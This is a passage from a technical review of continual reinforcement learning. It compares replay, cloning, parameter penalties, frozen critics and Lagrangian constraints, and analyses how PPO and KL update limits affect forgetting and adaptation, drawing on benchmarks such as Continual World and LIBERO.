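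RECALL's reference policy is the one from the end of each old task, whereas CLEAR's is whatever policy the agent had when it collected the data, which may have been a poor one. RECALL's penalty covers all the states the agent stored during the task, including those from early exploration, while the old-task KL counts only states that the finished policy visits. This difference can help. In the earlier example of the robot and the side aisle, the old-task KL did not reflect the danger because the old policy never entered the aisle. If the robot had explored the aisle early in training, RECALL's penalty would include the states stored there.

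Cloning needs much less data than replay. ClonEx, an earlier method, clones the old policy on 10,000 stored samples per task, which is 1% of the experience. It also starts each new task with the output layer of whichever old task works best there. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ClonEx reached an average success rate of 0.85 on the ten-task sequence, against 0.89 for RECALL and 0.26 for replaying everything. After a second pass through the ten tasks, ClonEx fell to 0.82 and full replay to 0.09, while RECALL rose to 0.90.

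When even 10,000 samples per task are too many to keep, or privacy prevents keeping any, a method can store the old policy instead of the old states. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) freezes a copy of the model at the start of each task and has the current model write groups of answers to the new task's prompts. It scores every answer for correctness and for how well it preserves earlier knowledge. The method therefore measures change on current-task states, which has the weakness described before.

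### Replay with a Fisher penalty

Wang, Gupta and MacLellan combine a parameter penalty with replay from a generative model. Their loss is the sum of the new task's loss, β times the loss on generated data that imitate the old tasks, and λ times the EWC penalty. The method doesn't need to store old data, but it does store the parameters and a Fisher estimate from the end of each task.

Replay and the penalty overlap close to the solution of an old task, where the gradient of the replayed loss is approximately F(θ − θ_old) and the gradient of the penalty is λF(θ − θ_old). There the penalty works like extra replay. Further away, the quadratic formula fails and only the replayed data provide information about the old task. The penalty helps most when the generated data are slightly wrong, because those errors accumulate from task to task and the penalty limits how far they can move the parameters.

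In diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise step by step, the gradients of different samples in the later steps point in almost the same direction, so a single vector can represent most of the matrix F, including its off-diagonal part. The method uses this vector instead of the diagonal of F.

Wang, Gupta and MacLellan trained a *diffusion policy*, a diffusion model that produces short sequences of robot movements, on the ten tasks of Continual World. It learned by imitating 2,500 demonstrations per task from scripted experts, not from rewards. Combining replay with EWC gave 88.3% average success, compared with 85.3% for replay alone, 17.6% for EWC alone and 17.9% with no protection. With the combined method, the success rate on a task fell by an average of 4.4 points between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence, compared with 8.2 points for replay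 alone.

Replay therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain. The penalty added three points, about one and a half standard errors, so its effect could be partly chance. The combined method and replay alone differed most clearly in how fast they recovered. During the last task, the combined method brought the first task back to 90% of its original success within 2 training steps, while replay alone needed 8,000. After most earlier task switches, the two recovered about equally fast.

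These results look very different next to those of Zhang and colleagues on the same ten tasks:

| Method | Reinforcement learning, stored data | Imitation, generated data |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10% | 17.9% |
| EWC alone | 61% | 17.6% |
| Replay alone | 26% | 85.3% |
| Replay with cloning and rescaled values | 89% | not tested |
| Replay with a Fisher penalty | not tested | 88.3% |

EWC and replay swap places between the two studies. Replay probably scores high in the right-hand column because an imitation learner lacks the shared critic that ruined replay in the reinforcement learning experiments. The weak EWC result is harder to explain because the studies differ in the type of policy and in how they estimated F. Success with imitation is poor evidence that the combined method would work for an agent that learns from rewards. Wang, Gupta and MacLellan also acknowledge that the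 method assumes the first task's solution lies close to one that works for later tasks, which becomes less likely as tasks differ more.

### A frozen critic

Zeng and colleagues also use stored data, but they protect the old value estimates as well as the old actions. Their method, CRL-VLA, trains a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. At the end of each task, it saves a frozen copy of the critic's output layers, and a new critic then learns the next task. The policy and both critics get their features from the same large network, so training on the new task can change the features that the frozen copy receives.

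The loss has four parts:

| Part | Data | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| PPO loss | new task | raises the new return, and training stops early if the current-task KL passes a target |
| α · KL(old ‖ new) | stored old states | keeps the old action probabilities |
| β · squared change in the frozen critic's output | stored old states | keeps the shared features that the old value estimates depend on |
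| η · squared error of the new critic | new task | learns the new task's values |

In the appendix, the second part becomes a squared error between the policy's output and the stored action, which is ordinary cloning.

The problem statement rules out data from earlier tasks, but the algorithm fills a buffer with old-task states and samples from it throughout the new task. It is therefore a form of replay or cloning, and a fair comparison has to give competing methods the same storage.

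The theoretical case for the frozen critic is weak. In the earlier example, the corollary's bound on the estimated advantages was still 200 with a perfect critic, and only 220 with a critic that is wrong by up to 10. If the frozen critic helps, it's more likely because it keeps the shared features stable.

The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Zeng and colleagues tried one version with a critic that values states and another with a critic that values state-action pairs. The table shows average success over all tasks at the end of training:

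| Method | Placing bowls | Groceries, first set | Groceries, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Experience replay | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All tasks trained together | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| CRL-VLA, state critic | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| CRL-VLA, state-action critic | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The state critic finished far behind the state-action critic on the bowls, but the state-action critic came last on the second set of groceries, well below training with no protection. Zeng and colleagues suggest that values tied to particular actions interfere when similar scenes call for different movements. That may be right, but to choose a critic on that basis, a designer would have to know in advance which kind of task sequence is coming.

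Only the bowl tasks properly tested forgetting, because the unprotected model lost nothing on the old grocery tasks and improved on them by 0.07 in the first set. The state critic therefore came first on tasks where there was little forgetting to prevent. On the bowls, the state critic lost about 0.5, compared with 0.62 for the unprotected model.

The KL term on old tasks seems to have contributed little. On a fourth set of tasks, final success was 0.91 with the KL weight at zero, 0.98 at 10⁻⁵, 0.91 at 10⁻³, 0.96 at 10⁻² and 0.90 at 10⁻¹. These results show no clear trend, and the tables give no error ranges. The listed configuration uses a weight of 10⁻⁶, which nearly removes the term.

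### Putting a multiplier on the old return

None of these losses contains δ, the tolerated drop in the old return. Zeng and colleagues call α, β and η Lagrange multipliers, but they fix all three before training. In an actual Lagrangian method, the multiplier changes whenever the constraint is broken or has room to spare. To solve the constrained problem, the agent would maximise

J_new(π) + μ · [ J_old(π) − J_old(π_old) + δ ]

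over policies, and after each round update the multiplier by

μ ← max( 0, μ − κ · [ J_old(π) − J_old(π_old) + δ ] )

where κ is a step size. The bracket is negative when the old return has dropped by more than δ, so μ rises and the old goal counts for more. When there is room to spare, μ falls, and at zero the old goal has no influence on training.

In the earlier example of a two-action agent that can't see which goal is active, the old return equals the probability p of choosing A. With δ = 0.10, p may fall from 0.99 to 0.89. While μ = 0, the agent moves towards B. Once p drops below 0.89, μ starts to rise, and when μ passes 1 the agent moves back towards A. The multiplier keeps p near 0.89, though p swings around that value. As shown earlier, no fixed penalty weight could have held p near 0.89. Adding a quadratic penalty on the violation damps the swings, and the combination of multiplier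 and penalty is called the *method of multipliers*.

If the agent can see the goal and stores its policy in a lookup table, the return on old tasks never falls, μ stays at zero, and the constraint has no effect.

The final value of μ also equals the rate at which the new return would rise if the designer loosened δ slightly. In the two-action example, this rate is 1. *Primal Dual Continual Learning* uses this property in supervised learning. It gives each old task its own multiplier, which sets how heavily that task's replayed data count, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. A large multiplier marks a difficult task, and the method divides its storage between tasks according to their multipliers.

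Every update of μ requires an estimate of J_old, which can be hard to obtain. A robot would have to return to the old task, which the usual continual-learning setting does not allow, or estimate the return from stored data, which becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. For a language model whose answers a program can check, storing the old prompts is enough, because the current model can answer them again. Even so, at a success rate of 90%, a test on 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so it can hardly detect a 5-point loss. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 prompts for every update of μ.

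Two recent methods avoid the problem by applying the multipliers to constraints that are easier to measure. *SAMBAR* (2026) trains vision-language-action models by imitation and uses the method of multipliers to keep the parameters near their values after the previous task, which requires no old demonstrations. If the constraint applies equally to all parameters, it can be so strict that it prevents the model from learning anything new as well as from forgetting. *SAMBAR* therefore weights the constraint by each parameter's importance, relaxing it for less important parameters.

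*From Weights to Features* (2026) constrains the features inside a language model, which it identifies with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate components. The change d in a feature that matters for old tasks must stay below a tolerance ε. Other constraints require the model to change by at least a certain amount on the new task, so that protection can't stop learning altogether. The method subtracts a cost aμ² for using the multiplier, which gives the best μ a closed form:

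μ = (d − ε) / 2a if d > ε, and 0 otherwise

The result is a penalty of (d − ε)²/4a when the change d exceeds the tolerance ε, and no penalty otherwise. This is simpler than updating μ round by round, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If the new task pulls on the feature with a constant force g, the change settles at 2a·g above the tolerance, whereas an ordinary multiplier would keep rising until the violation disappeared.

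## How update limits slow the learning of a new goal

If each update can move the policy only a short distance, a policy far from the best one for the new goal needs many updates to reach it, and we can calculate how many from the limit's formula. Other things also slow an agent down after a change of goal, and loosening the limit can make some of them worse.

### How many updates a limit requires

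As shown earlier, a KL limit of δ lets the mean of a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread σ move by at most σ√(2δ) per update. Suppose the new goal needs a steering angle 1 unit away from the old one. With δ = 0.01, the mean needs at least 8 updates to get there if σ = 1 and 71 if σ = 0.1, so a policy that has learned to act precisely adapts about ten times more slowly. If a robot has to move eight joints by 1 unit each, the KL divergences of the joints add up, and the minimum rises to 20 updates for σ = 1 and 200 for σ = 0.1.

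Whether 200 updates is a lot depends on how long the task lasts. In the simulated robot experiments of Liu and colleagues, each task lasted a million steps and PPO collected 2,048 steps per round, or 488 rounds per task. With those settings and a KL limit of 0.01, the eight-joint robot would spend two-fifths of the task just reaching the new behaviour.

Because the limit applies to the average KL, an agent that needs new behaviour in only 1% of the states it visits can use 100 times the limit in each of those states. With σ = 0.1, the mean then moves 1 unit in 8 updates instead of 71.

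The policy can also reach the new goal in fewer updates by widening its spread, moving its mean, and narrowing its spread again. Changing σ by a small fraction x gives a KL divergence of about x² nats, so a limit of 0.01 allows a change of about 10% per update. The shortest route of this kind, starting and ending at σ = 0.1, takes about 40 updates rather than 71. But wider noise often lowers the reward at first, so an agent trained to increase reward may never find this route.

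For discrete actions, if PPO's clip were a hard cap, so that no probability could rise by more than a factor of 1.2 per round, an action would need 22 rounds to rise from 1% to 50% and 72 to rise from one in a million to 50%. A KL limit in TRPO's order lets rare actions rise much faster. Raising a probability from almost nothing to a small value q produces a KL divergence of only about q nats, so with δ = 0.01 an action can go from one in a million to 1% in a single update. From 1%, it passes 50% at the tenth update, as in the earlier example of drift. The full rise takes about 11 updates instead of 72.

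PPO's clipping does not strictly cap how far the policy can move. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found that many passes over each batch could still help even with ε = 0, which ought to freeze the policy. The likely reason is the overshoot described earlier, which the optimiser's momentum makes worse. The figures of 22 and 72 are therefore rough guides for clipped PPO, not minimums.

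### What a committed policy costs

An agent that has finished an old task is often nearly certain of its actions. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved how much this certainty costs when the agent learns with the natural gradient, the direction F⁻¹g that TRPO also uses. For a softmax policy stored as a lookup table, each update has a simple form:

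π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp( η · A_t(s, a) / (1 − γ) ) / Z_t(s)

Here η is the step size and Z_t(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The updated policy solves the KL-penalised problem derived earlier for a frozen reference, except that the reference is now the policy before the update and the penalty per nat is (1 − γ)/η. A small η therefore limits the update strongly.

To see how the starting policy enters, take the logarithm of the update and average it over the actions of the best policy π*. The performance difference lemma then gives

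J(π*) − J(π_t) = (1/η) · E[ KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) + ln Z_t ], with s from the states π* visits

When we add this up over T updates, each KL term cancels against the next, and only the KL from the starting policy π_0 remains. The ln Z terms can't add up to much, because each one is bounded by an improvement in return and the return has a maximum. With rewards between 0 and 1, the result is

J(π*) − J(π_T) ≤ E[ KL(π*‖π_0) ] / (ηT) + 1 / ((1 − γ)² T)

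In the two-action example, the best policy for the new goal always picks B, so KL(π*‖π_0) is minus the logarithm of B's starting probability. That is 4.6 nats if B starts at 1% and 13.8 nats if it starts at one in a million, so making B 10,000 times less likely only triples this term. The term is averaged only over the states that the new best policy visits, so the old policy's strong preferences in other states don't add to it.

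The proof assumes exact advantages in every state. Under that assumption, a larger η always improves the bound, so there is no reason to limit the updates. Limits are useful because real agents have only estimates of the advantages. The bound's second term doesn't depend on the starting policy, and for γ = 0.99 it is 10,000/T. Since returns can't exceed 100, the bound is uninformative for the first 100 updates.

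### Plain gradients and rare actions

PPO and GRPO use ordinary gradients, not F⁻¹g. For a softmax policy, the slope of the return with respect to the parameter for action a in state s is

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

The factor π(a|s) makes learning slow whenever the policy rarely chooses a good action. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that after t updates the gap to the best return is at most a constant times 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. If c is 1%, the factor 1/c² is 10,000.

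The table shows how many updates it takes to raise B's probability to 50% in the two-action example. The gradient methods use exact gradients.

| Rule | From 1% | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL limit of 0.01, old to new | 10 | 11 |
| Natural gradient, η = 0.5 | 10 | 28 |
| Hard ratio cap of 1.2 | 22 | 72 |
| Plain softmax gradient, step size 0.4 | 137 | 1.25 million |

Step size affects the numbers in each column, so the useful comparison is along the rows. As the starting probability falls, the slowdown from a committed policy grows logarithmically or more slowly with the first three rules, but roughly in inverse proportion to that probability with plain gradients. The last row has no update limit. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's step, such as Adam, should undo part of the slowdown.

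With more than two actions, a plain gradient can also move the policy toward the wrong action first. Mei and colleagues ran a task with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 twice, each time starting with a policy that chose the worst action 94% of the time. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two values swapped, it first settled on the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. The delay can be far worse in longer tasks. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes tasks in which plain softmax gradients need exponentially many updates to bring the gap to optimal performance below a fixed constant.

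A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Mei and colleagues proved that with this bonus the gap shrinks exponentially in the number of updates. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with the uniform policy as its frozen reference. It keeps unused actions available for a later goal, but it also pulls the policy away from what it has learned. With a bonus weight of 0.5, the best policy in the two-action example picks the rewarded action only 88% of the time.

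All the numbers so far are for an agent that knows the advantage of every action. In practice, it learns about an action only by trying it. In a batch of 2,048 steps from a single state, an action with a probability of 1% appears about 20 times. An action with a probability of one in a million appears on average once in 488 batches, which is far longer than the 72 rounds a ratio cap would then need. For a Gaussian policy with σ = 0.1, an action 1 unit from the mean is ten standard deviations away, and the agent will practically never try it. The policy can still get there if the reward improves gradually along the way, but if only the target action is rewarded, changing the limit will not help.

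### When the limit is too loose

Learning can also stall when an update limit is too weak. Beukman and colleagues treat each round of PPO as one step of gradient ascent with noisy gradients. The limit sets the length of the step, and the amount of data per round determines how noisy the gradient is. If the steps are too long for that level of noise, the policy jumps back and forth around a good solution without settling on it.

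The experiments used simulated walking robots with 512 different bodies and a version of PPO whose reference is a moving average of recent parameters. The older the average, the more it restricts changes to the policy. With a reference only about eight gradient steps old, performance stayed well below the best runs at every learning rate tested. In a typical PPO setup, with 256 minibatches and eight passes over each batch, the reference is on average 1,024 steps old.

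With a weak limit, performance levelled off early even though the updates and gradients stayed large. When Beukman and colleagues loaded saved agents from this plateau and strengthened the limit, learning resumed at once, and the agents reached the same level as those trained under the stronger limit throughout. The network could therefore still learn, and the data were good enough to learn from. Weakening the limit in a good agent brought its performance down to the weak-limit plateau. Under very strong limits, agents learned too slowly for the number of samples available.

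The best strength for the update limit depends on how long training lasts. Smaller updates worked better in longer runs, because slow progress matters less there and final performance matters more. Collecting more data per round also helps, since it reduces noise. With over a million simulated environments in parallel, PPO kept improving for a trillion steps in a physics game where it had stalled before ten billion with standard settings.

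The robot experiments kept the same 512 bodies throughout, so they didn't test a change of goal. The same reasoning suggests that an agent could take long steps just after its goal changes, when it is far from the new optimum, and shorter ones later. A fixed limit is a compromise between the two.

### A penalty that fades with distance

Liu and colleagues saw the same signs after a change of task: large updates, large gradients and no progress. They trained PPO on levels of the video game StarPilot in order of difficulty. PPO learned each level when it started from scratch, but when it trained on them in sequence, its performance collapsed after the first. Repeatedly perturbing the network's weights, a way to restore its capacity to learn, improved the score on the first level but didn't prevent the collapse. Neither a wider clip nor one that widened over time helped, so an overly tight clip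 can't have caused the collapse.

Their explanation is that PPO's updates lack direction, and they tried adding penalties on the distance from the reference policy. In the experiment on successive levels, two penalties helped immediately. One was the *inverse KL*, which is the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one. The other was the *Pearson* penalty, half the average of (r − 1)², where r is the probability ratio. Both keep growing as the policy moves away, which Liu and colleagues regard as a drawback when the new goal needs very different behaviour. Their own method, *Gaussian Trust Region Policy Optimization* (GTR), therefore adds a bounded penalty to PPO's clipped objective:

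(η/2) · ( 1 − e^{−(r − 1)²} )

The slope of a penalty tells us how hard it pulls the ratio back towards 1. For a penalty weight η of 1, the slopes are:

| Ratio r | Inverse KL | Pearson | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

The three penalties are almost the same near the reference. Far above it, the pull of the Gaussian penalty nearly disappears, so a policy that has already moved a long way can stay there.

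GTR is looser than the other two penalties but never looser than plain PPO. Once an action with a positive advantage has a ratio above 1.2, the clipped objective no longer pushes it, but the Gaussian penalty still pulls it back, though only weakly at large ratios. In the control tasks, Liu and colleagues set η to the size of the advantage divided by ε. With ε = 0.2, the pull at a ratio of 1.2 is 96% as strong as the push from the advantage, so the ratio almost stops rising there. Some of GTR's benefit may therefore come from tightening PPO's limit, as Beukman and colleagues' account would predict. Liu and colleagues report no run with a narrower clip or more data per round, which would have tested this.

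GTR did best in every domain tested. A simulated walker learned to stand, walk and run in turn, and a simulated dog learned to stand, walk, run and trot, with both sequences repeated. GTR's peak performance was up to 25% above that of strong baselines, and its returns rose faster after each switch. It also led when the agent alternated between four different robot bodies, in either order. In Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft, PPO learned early to open chests but kept to its old strategy of mining. GTR learned to do so slightly later, then used the resources to hunt monsters and reached the highest return. Widening the clip in Craftax lowered PPO's performance, while GTR learned more slowly but ended at the same level. GTR also beat GRPO on four sets of mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

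One of their results is hard to reconcile with the explanation. In a later ablation, they trained PPO with KL penalties at three fixed strengths and one that decayed over time, and all four versions collapsed on the same game, even though the inverse KL penalty had helped in the earlier experiment. The two tests may have used different orders of the KL divergence or different weights, but they don't state which order the ablation used. Until someone explains the difference, the ablation is weak evidence that the shape of the penalty is what matters. The control, Craftax and ablation results also come from only three random seeds.

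The experiments don't test retention directly either. When a task came round again, the agents usually passed their previous best score, but only after training on it again. Nobody measured performance on the old task just before this retraining. The formula suggests that retention may be weak, because if a policy gives up an old action completely, r falls to zero and the penalty is only 0.32η, however important the action was. Liu and colleagues list this release of abandoned actions as one of their design principles, called the "forgetting mechanism".

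In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, PPO struggled to maintain its performance despite its clipped objective, even when the environment's dynamics changed gradually.

### The spread of a Gaussian policy

In the walker and dog tasks, GTR also kept the policies' entropy higher, which for these Gaussian policies means a wider spread. The wider spread may itself have helped the agents adapt. Grieco and colleagues studied what happens to PPO as the standard deviation σ shrinks. The gradient of the log-probability of an action a with respect to the mean μ is (a − μ)/σ². A typical action lies about σ from the mean, so the gradient is about 1/σ in size. Differentiating again gives a curvature of 1/σ².

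Two theorems extend this argument to PPO's clipped objective. As σ goes to zero, the expected size of the gradient grows at least like 1/σ, and the largest curvature of the loss grows at least like 1/σ². The theorems assume that certain averages are finite and that some constants don't vanish as σ shrinks. In a simulated robot arm, Grieco and colleagues reset σ every 500 rounds and fitted the growth of the gradient and curvature between resets. Over 30 seeds, the fitted exponents were 1.24 for the gradient and 2.20 for the curvature. At a given σ, the curvature was about nine times larger in the last cycle than in the first, so factors other than σ were also making the loss surface sharper.

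According to a third theorem, the curvature becomes concentrated in at most as many directions as the number of action dimensions times the batch size. This bound is not very informative for the paper's own robot, because seven action dimensions and minibatches of 24,576 samples give a maximum of about 172,000 directions, while the policy network has fewer than 7,000 parameters.

The same change in the policy's mean produces 100 times as much KL divergence at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 1. As σ shrinks, an algorithm that enforces its KL limit must therefore change the mean more slowly, and one that keeps its usual step size exceeds the limit.

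Both outcomes appeared when Grieco and colleagues reran the changing-friction experiment of Dohare and colleagues, known as Slippery Ant, with 100 seeds and recorded σ. In standard PPO, σ and the reward collapsed together, while the two remedies from the original study, the weight penalty and the re-initialisation of units, both kept σ larger. Grieco and colleagues then ran two further tests with standard PPO:

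- With σ following its usual decline and the learning rate shrinking in proportion to σ², the collapse disappeared, but the reward stayed just above 2,000. Other methods reached about 4,000.
- With σ following the schedule from the runs with the weight penalty, standard PPO matched the rewards of those runs, although it had no penalty of its own.

The first test shows that small steps keep an agent with little spread stable but leave it slow to learn. The second suggests that the weight penalty worked mainly by keeping the spread from collapsing.

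When Grieco and colleagues evaluated the final policies without noise, re-initialising units gave an average reward 20% lower than either the weight penalty alone or the matched σ schedule. They conclude that the standard deviation can fully explain the success of such remedies, but their results don't fully support this. The weight penalty had a strength of 10⁻³ when used alone and 10⁻⁴ when combined with re-initialisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of re-initialising units. They also tested the schedule in only one environment.

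In a final experiment, a robot arm with seven joints first learned to reach target positions. Then its base joint was locked, and it trained for another 500 rounds. Grieco and colleagues compared three strengths of entropy bonus with a single reset of σ to its initial value of 1. After the reset, the arm solved the task within 100 rounds, far ahead of the other versions. They then ran each method's median policy on a real arm with 50 target points. The reset version scored 0.045 on average, where 0.1 is the maximum, and the others scored between −0.013 and −0.009. The differences are statistically significant, but the tests compare 50 targets for a single trained policy per method, so they provide little evidence of how much the results would vary between training runs.

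The update limit may have been part of the problem in this experiment, because this version of PPO adjusts its learning rate to target a KL of 0.01 per round. If σ had shrunk to 0.1 before the joint was locked, and all seven joints had to move equally, this target would let each mean move about 0.005 per round, or 0.5 in 100 rounds. After the reset, the same target would allow ten times as much. The reset also makes the arm try a wider range of movements, so the experiment can't separate the two benefits.

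This reset is too large for any ordinary update. Widening the standard deviations of seven independent actions from 0.1 to 1 gives a KL divergence of 12.7 nats, measured from the old policy to the new one as in TRPO, which is more than a thousand times a limit of 0.01. The reset does not change the mean actions, so a robot that acts without noise would behave exactly as before. The robot could still lose the old skill in the training that follows, and Grieco and colleagues leave the link to forgetting for future work.

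### When the network's features collapse

A narrow spread can't explain every failure. In the Atari games that Moalla and colleagues studied, the actions are discrete, so there is no σ. When their agents collapsed, the policy became more random. Most units in the network's last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input, so the agent chose from the same nearly uniform distribution in every state.

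PPO's limit fails in such a network because updates from other states can keep changing a sample's probability ratio after that sample's own gradient has become zero. These side effects are small in a healthy network, where different states mostly use different features, but if only one feature still works, every update changes the policy in every state.

Moalla and colleagues analysed a case with two states and a single working feature. Suppose the feature is 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and the policy picks a good action half the time in both. A clip at 1.2 should stop the action's probability at 60% in each state. The probability reaches 60% in y first, and the samples from y then stop raising it. But the samples from x keep raising the probability in both states until x also reaches 60%. By then the probability in y is 77%, or 1.54 times its starting value. If the feature has opposite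 signs in the two states, updates from each state instead undo progress in the other.

The experiments covered six Atari games and four simulated robots, each robot with two types of network, and used five seeds per setting. The number of independent directions among the features, called the *rank*, fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot setups. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots, and it collapsed sooner with more passes over each batch. Feature quality was linked to how far the ratios left the interval only near the collapse. While the features were healthy, the correlation was not significant.

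Once the features had collapsed, the agent couldn't recover, because the network had also lost much of its ability to fit new outputs. The best remedy they found was a second limit, on the features themselves. It penalises the squared change in the last hidden layer's inputs from their values under the policy that collected the batch. With this penalty, they saw no more collapses on two of the games. It uses the same reference policy and states as PPO's clip but measures distance inside the network instead of at its output.

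Moalla and colleagues used fairly small networks without normalisation layers. Liu and colleagues added these layers, which keep the size of the internal signals steady, in their control and Craftax experiments so that damaged networks wouldn't distort the comparison. The type of penalty still made a difference. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) lists deteriorating features and noisy estimates of the objective as separate causes of trouble in PPO, and notes that larger batches of independently collected experience often improve learning. The agents that Beukman and colleagues revived by strengthening the limit are a clear example of trouble caused by noisy estimates, since a network with collapsed features couldn't have resumed learning at once.

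### Which delays come from the limit

The formulas predict how a change in the limit should affect a delay. For a Gaussian policy, the number of updates needed to reach the new behaviour is proportional to 1/√δ, so quadrupling the KL limit δ should halve it. For discrete actions, raising a hard cap from 1.2 to 1.4 should let an action's probability rise from 1% to 50% in 12 rounds instead of 22. If learning speeds up by about this much, the limit was the cause. If it doesn't, the delay probably has another cause, such as the agent not yet having sampled the rewarded action.

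By this test, PPO's clip did not hold the agents back in the StarPilot experiments, where widening it changed nothing. In Craftax, a wider clip made PPO perform worse. A limit that was too tight did slow learning in the experiments of Beukman and colleagues, but those agents had no old goal. The delays in Slippery Ant and in the network-collapse experiments began with changes inside the agent. A KL limit can still add to these delays, because it makes a policy with a narrow spread of actions change slowly.

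Limits slow learning most clearly when the reference policy lags far behind the current policy or never moves, as in Policy Consolidation and the robot arm kept close to its demonstrations. If the reference follows each update, a tight limit only delays the new behaviour, and enough training makes up for the delay. A penalty for moving away from a frozen reference also lowers the final performance on the new goal, as in the earlier two-action example, and further training won't change that.

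## Forgetting measured in control and robotics tasks

An agent that learns one robot task after another without protection against forgetting usually loses most of what it learned before. PPO's limit on policy updates did little to prevent this in the control-task experiments that used it, although those experiments never varied the limit.

### The Continual World benchmark

Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World in 2021 from ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering in a nail, closing a tap and unplugging a peg. The agent trains on each task for a million steps. The CW10 sequence goes through the ten tasks once, and CW20 goes through them twice. The learning algorithm is *soft actor-critic* (SAC), which rewards the policy for staying random and learns from a large buffer of stored experience. SAC doesn't limit how far an update can move the policy. The benchmark empties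 the buffer at every change of task, so a method can reuse old experience only if it saves it separately.

The table shows CW20 results, averaged over 20 seeds. Adding the forgetting score to the final success rate gives the success rate right after training on each task.

| Method | Right after training | At the end | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
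| Equal penalty on every parameter (L2) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all old data | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

The unprotected agent ended at 5%, the score of an agent that can do only the last of the twenty tasks. The L2 penalty and EWC nearly eliminated forgetting, but agents using them learned less. Forward transfer measures how much the protection slowed them. On a task where an agent trained only on that task averages 60% success over the million steps, a transfer of −0.17 means an average of 53%, and −0.71 means 32%. With full replay the average would be 6%, probably because of the shared critic described earlier.

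PackNet avoided this problem. After each task, it freezes the most important parameters and leaves the rest for later tasks. It requires the number of tasks in advance and the identity of the current task at test time.

Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that an agent that remembered everything useful from earlier tasks should reach a forward transfer of at least 0.46. No method came close, and transfer was worse on the second pass through the tasks than on the first. For an agent with no protection against forgetting, it fell from 0.32 to 0.08, even though the agent had already trained on all of the tasks. One cause they identified was that the replay buffer is emptied at the start of each task and SAC refills it with random actions. Learning from those actions damages what the policy can already do. Keeping the buffer, or exploring with the current policy, improved transfer when the agent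 trained on the same task twice in a row.

Forgetting can also slow new learning. In sequences of three tasks, learning the first often helped with learning the third, but training on an unrelated task in between removed much of the benefit, even when the agent used methods designed to prevent forgetting.

Scores have risen a lot since 2021. In *Mastering Continual Reinforcement Learning through Fine-Grained Sparse Network Allocation*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported 95% on CW10 and 87% on CW20 with five seeds and no forgetting. Their method, SSDE, gives each task its own part of the network, chosen using a written description of the task so that similar tasks share more parameters. A new task can use parameters that belong to earlier tasks, but training on it can't change them, so the old policies stay the same and the old-task KL is zero.

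In their comparison, the cloning method ClonEx reached 86% on CW10 and 87% on CW20. Its forward transfer on CW20 was 0.54, above the 2021 reference, while SSDE's was 0.29. So SSDE had the best retention but learned new tasks more slowly than ClonEx. The ranking on CW20 is also uncertain, because in the earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues, RECALL scored three points above SSDE's 87%, but ClonEx scored five points lower than it did here.

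The underlying learner also affects measured forgetting. In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that was reset at every CW10 task ended with 2% success and a forgetting score of 0.37. If that score uses the benchmark's formula, the agent reached only about 39% success right after training. Zheng and colleagues' unprotected agent reached 84%. Resetting explains part of this gap, but the learners probably differ as well.

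*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) criticises Continual World for using monolithic tasks, which can't show whether an agent recombines parts of old skills.

### PPO on the same robot tasks

None of these results involves an update limit, because SAC has none. Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues, in *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a short paper at the AAAI conference in 2025, compared SAC with PPO on five Continual World tasks, with 20 seeds. The table shows average success rates:

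| Protection | PPO, right after training | PPO, at the end | SAC, right after training | SAC, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| L2 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| EWC | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| PackNet | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Without protection against forgetting, PPO's forgetting score was 0.27 and SAC's was 0.76. PPO had much less to lose, so this gap isn't good evidence that its limit on policy updates preserves old skills. It lost 62% of what it had learned, against 78% for SAC. Even the remainder may not be retention. PPO's five final success rates add up to 0.82, and all of that could come from the fifth task, which the agent had no time to forget. The averages don't show how much came from each task.

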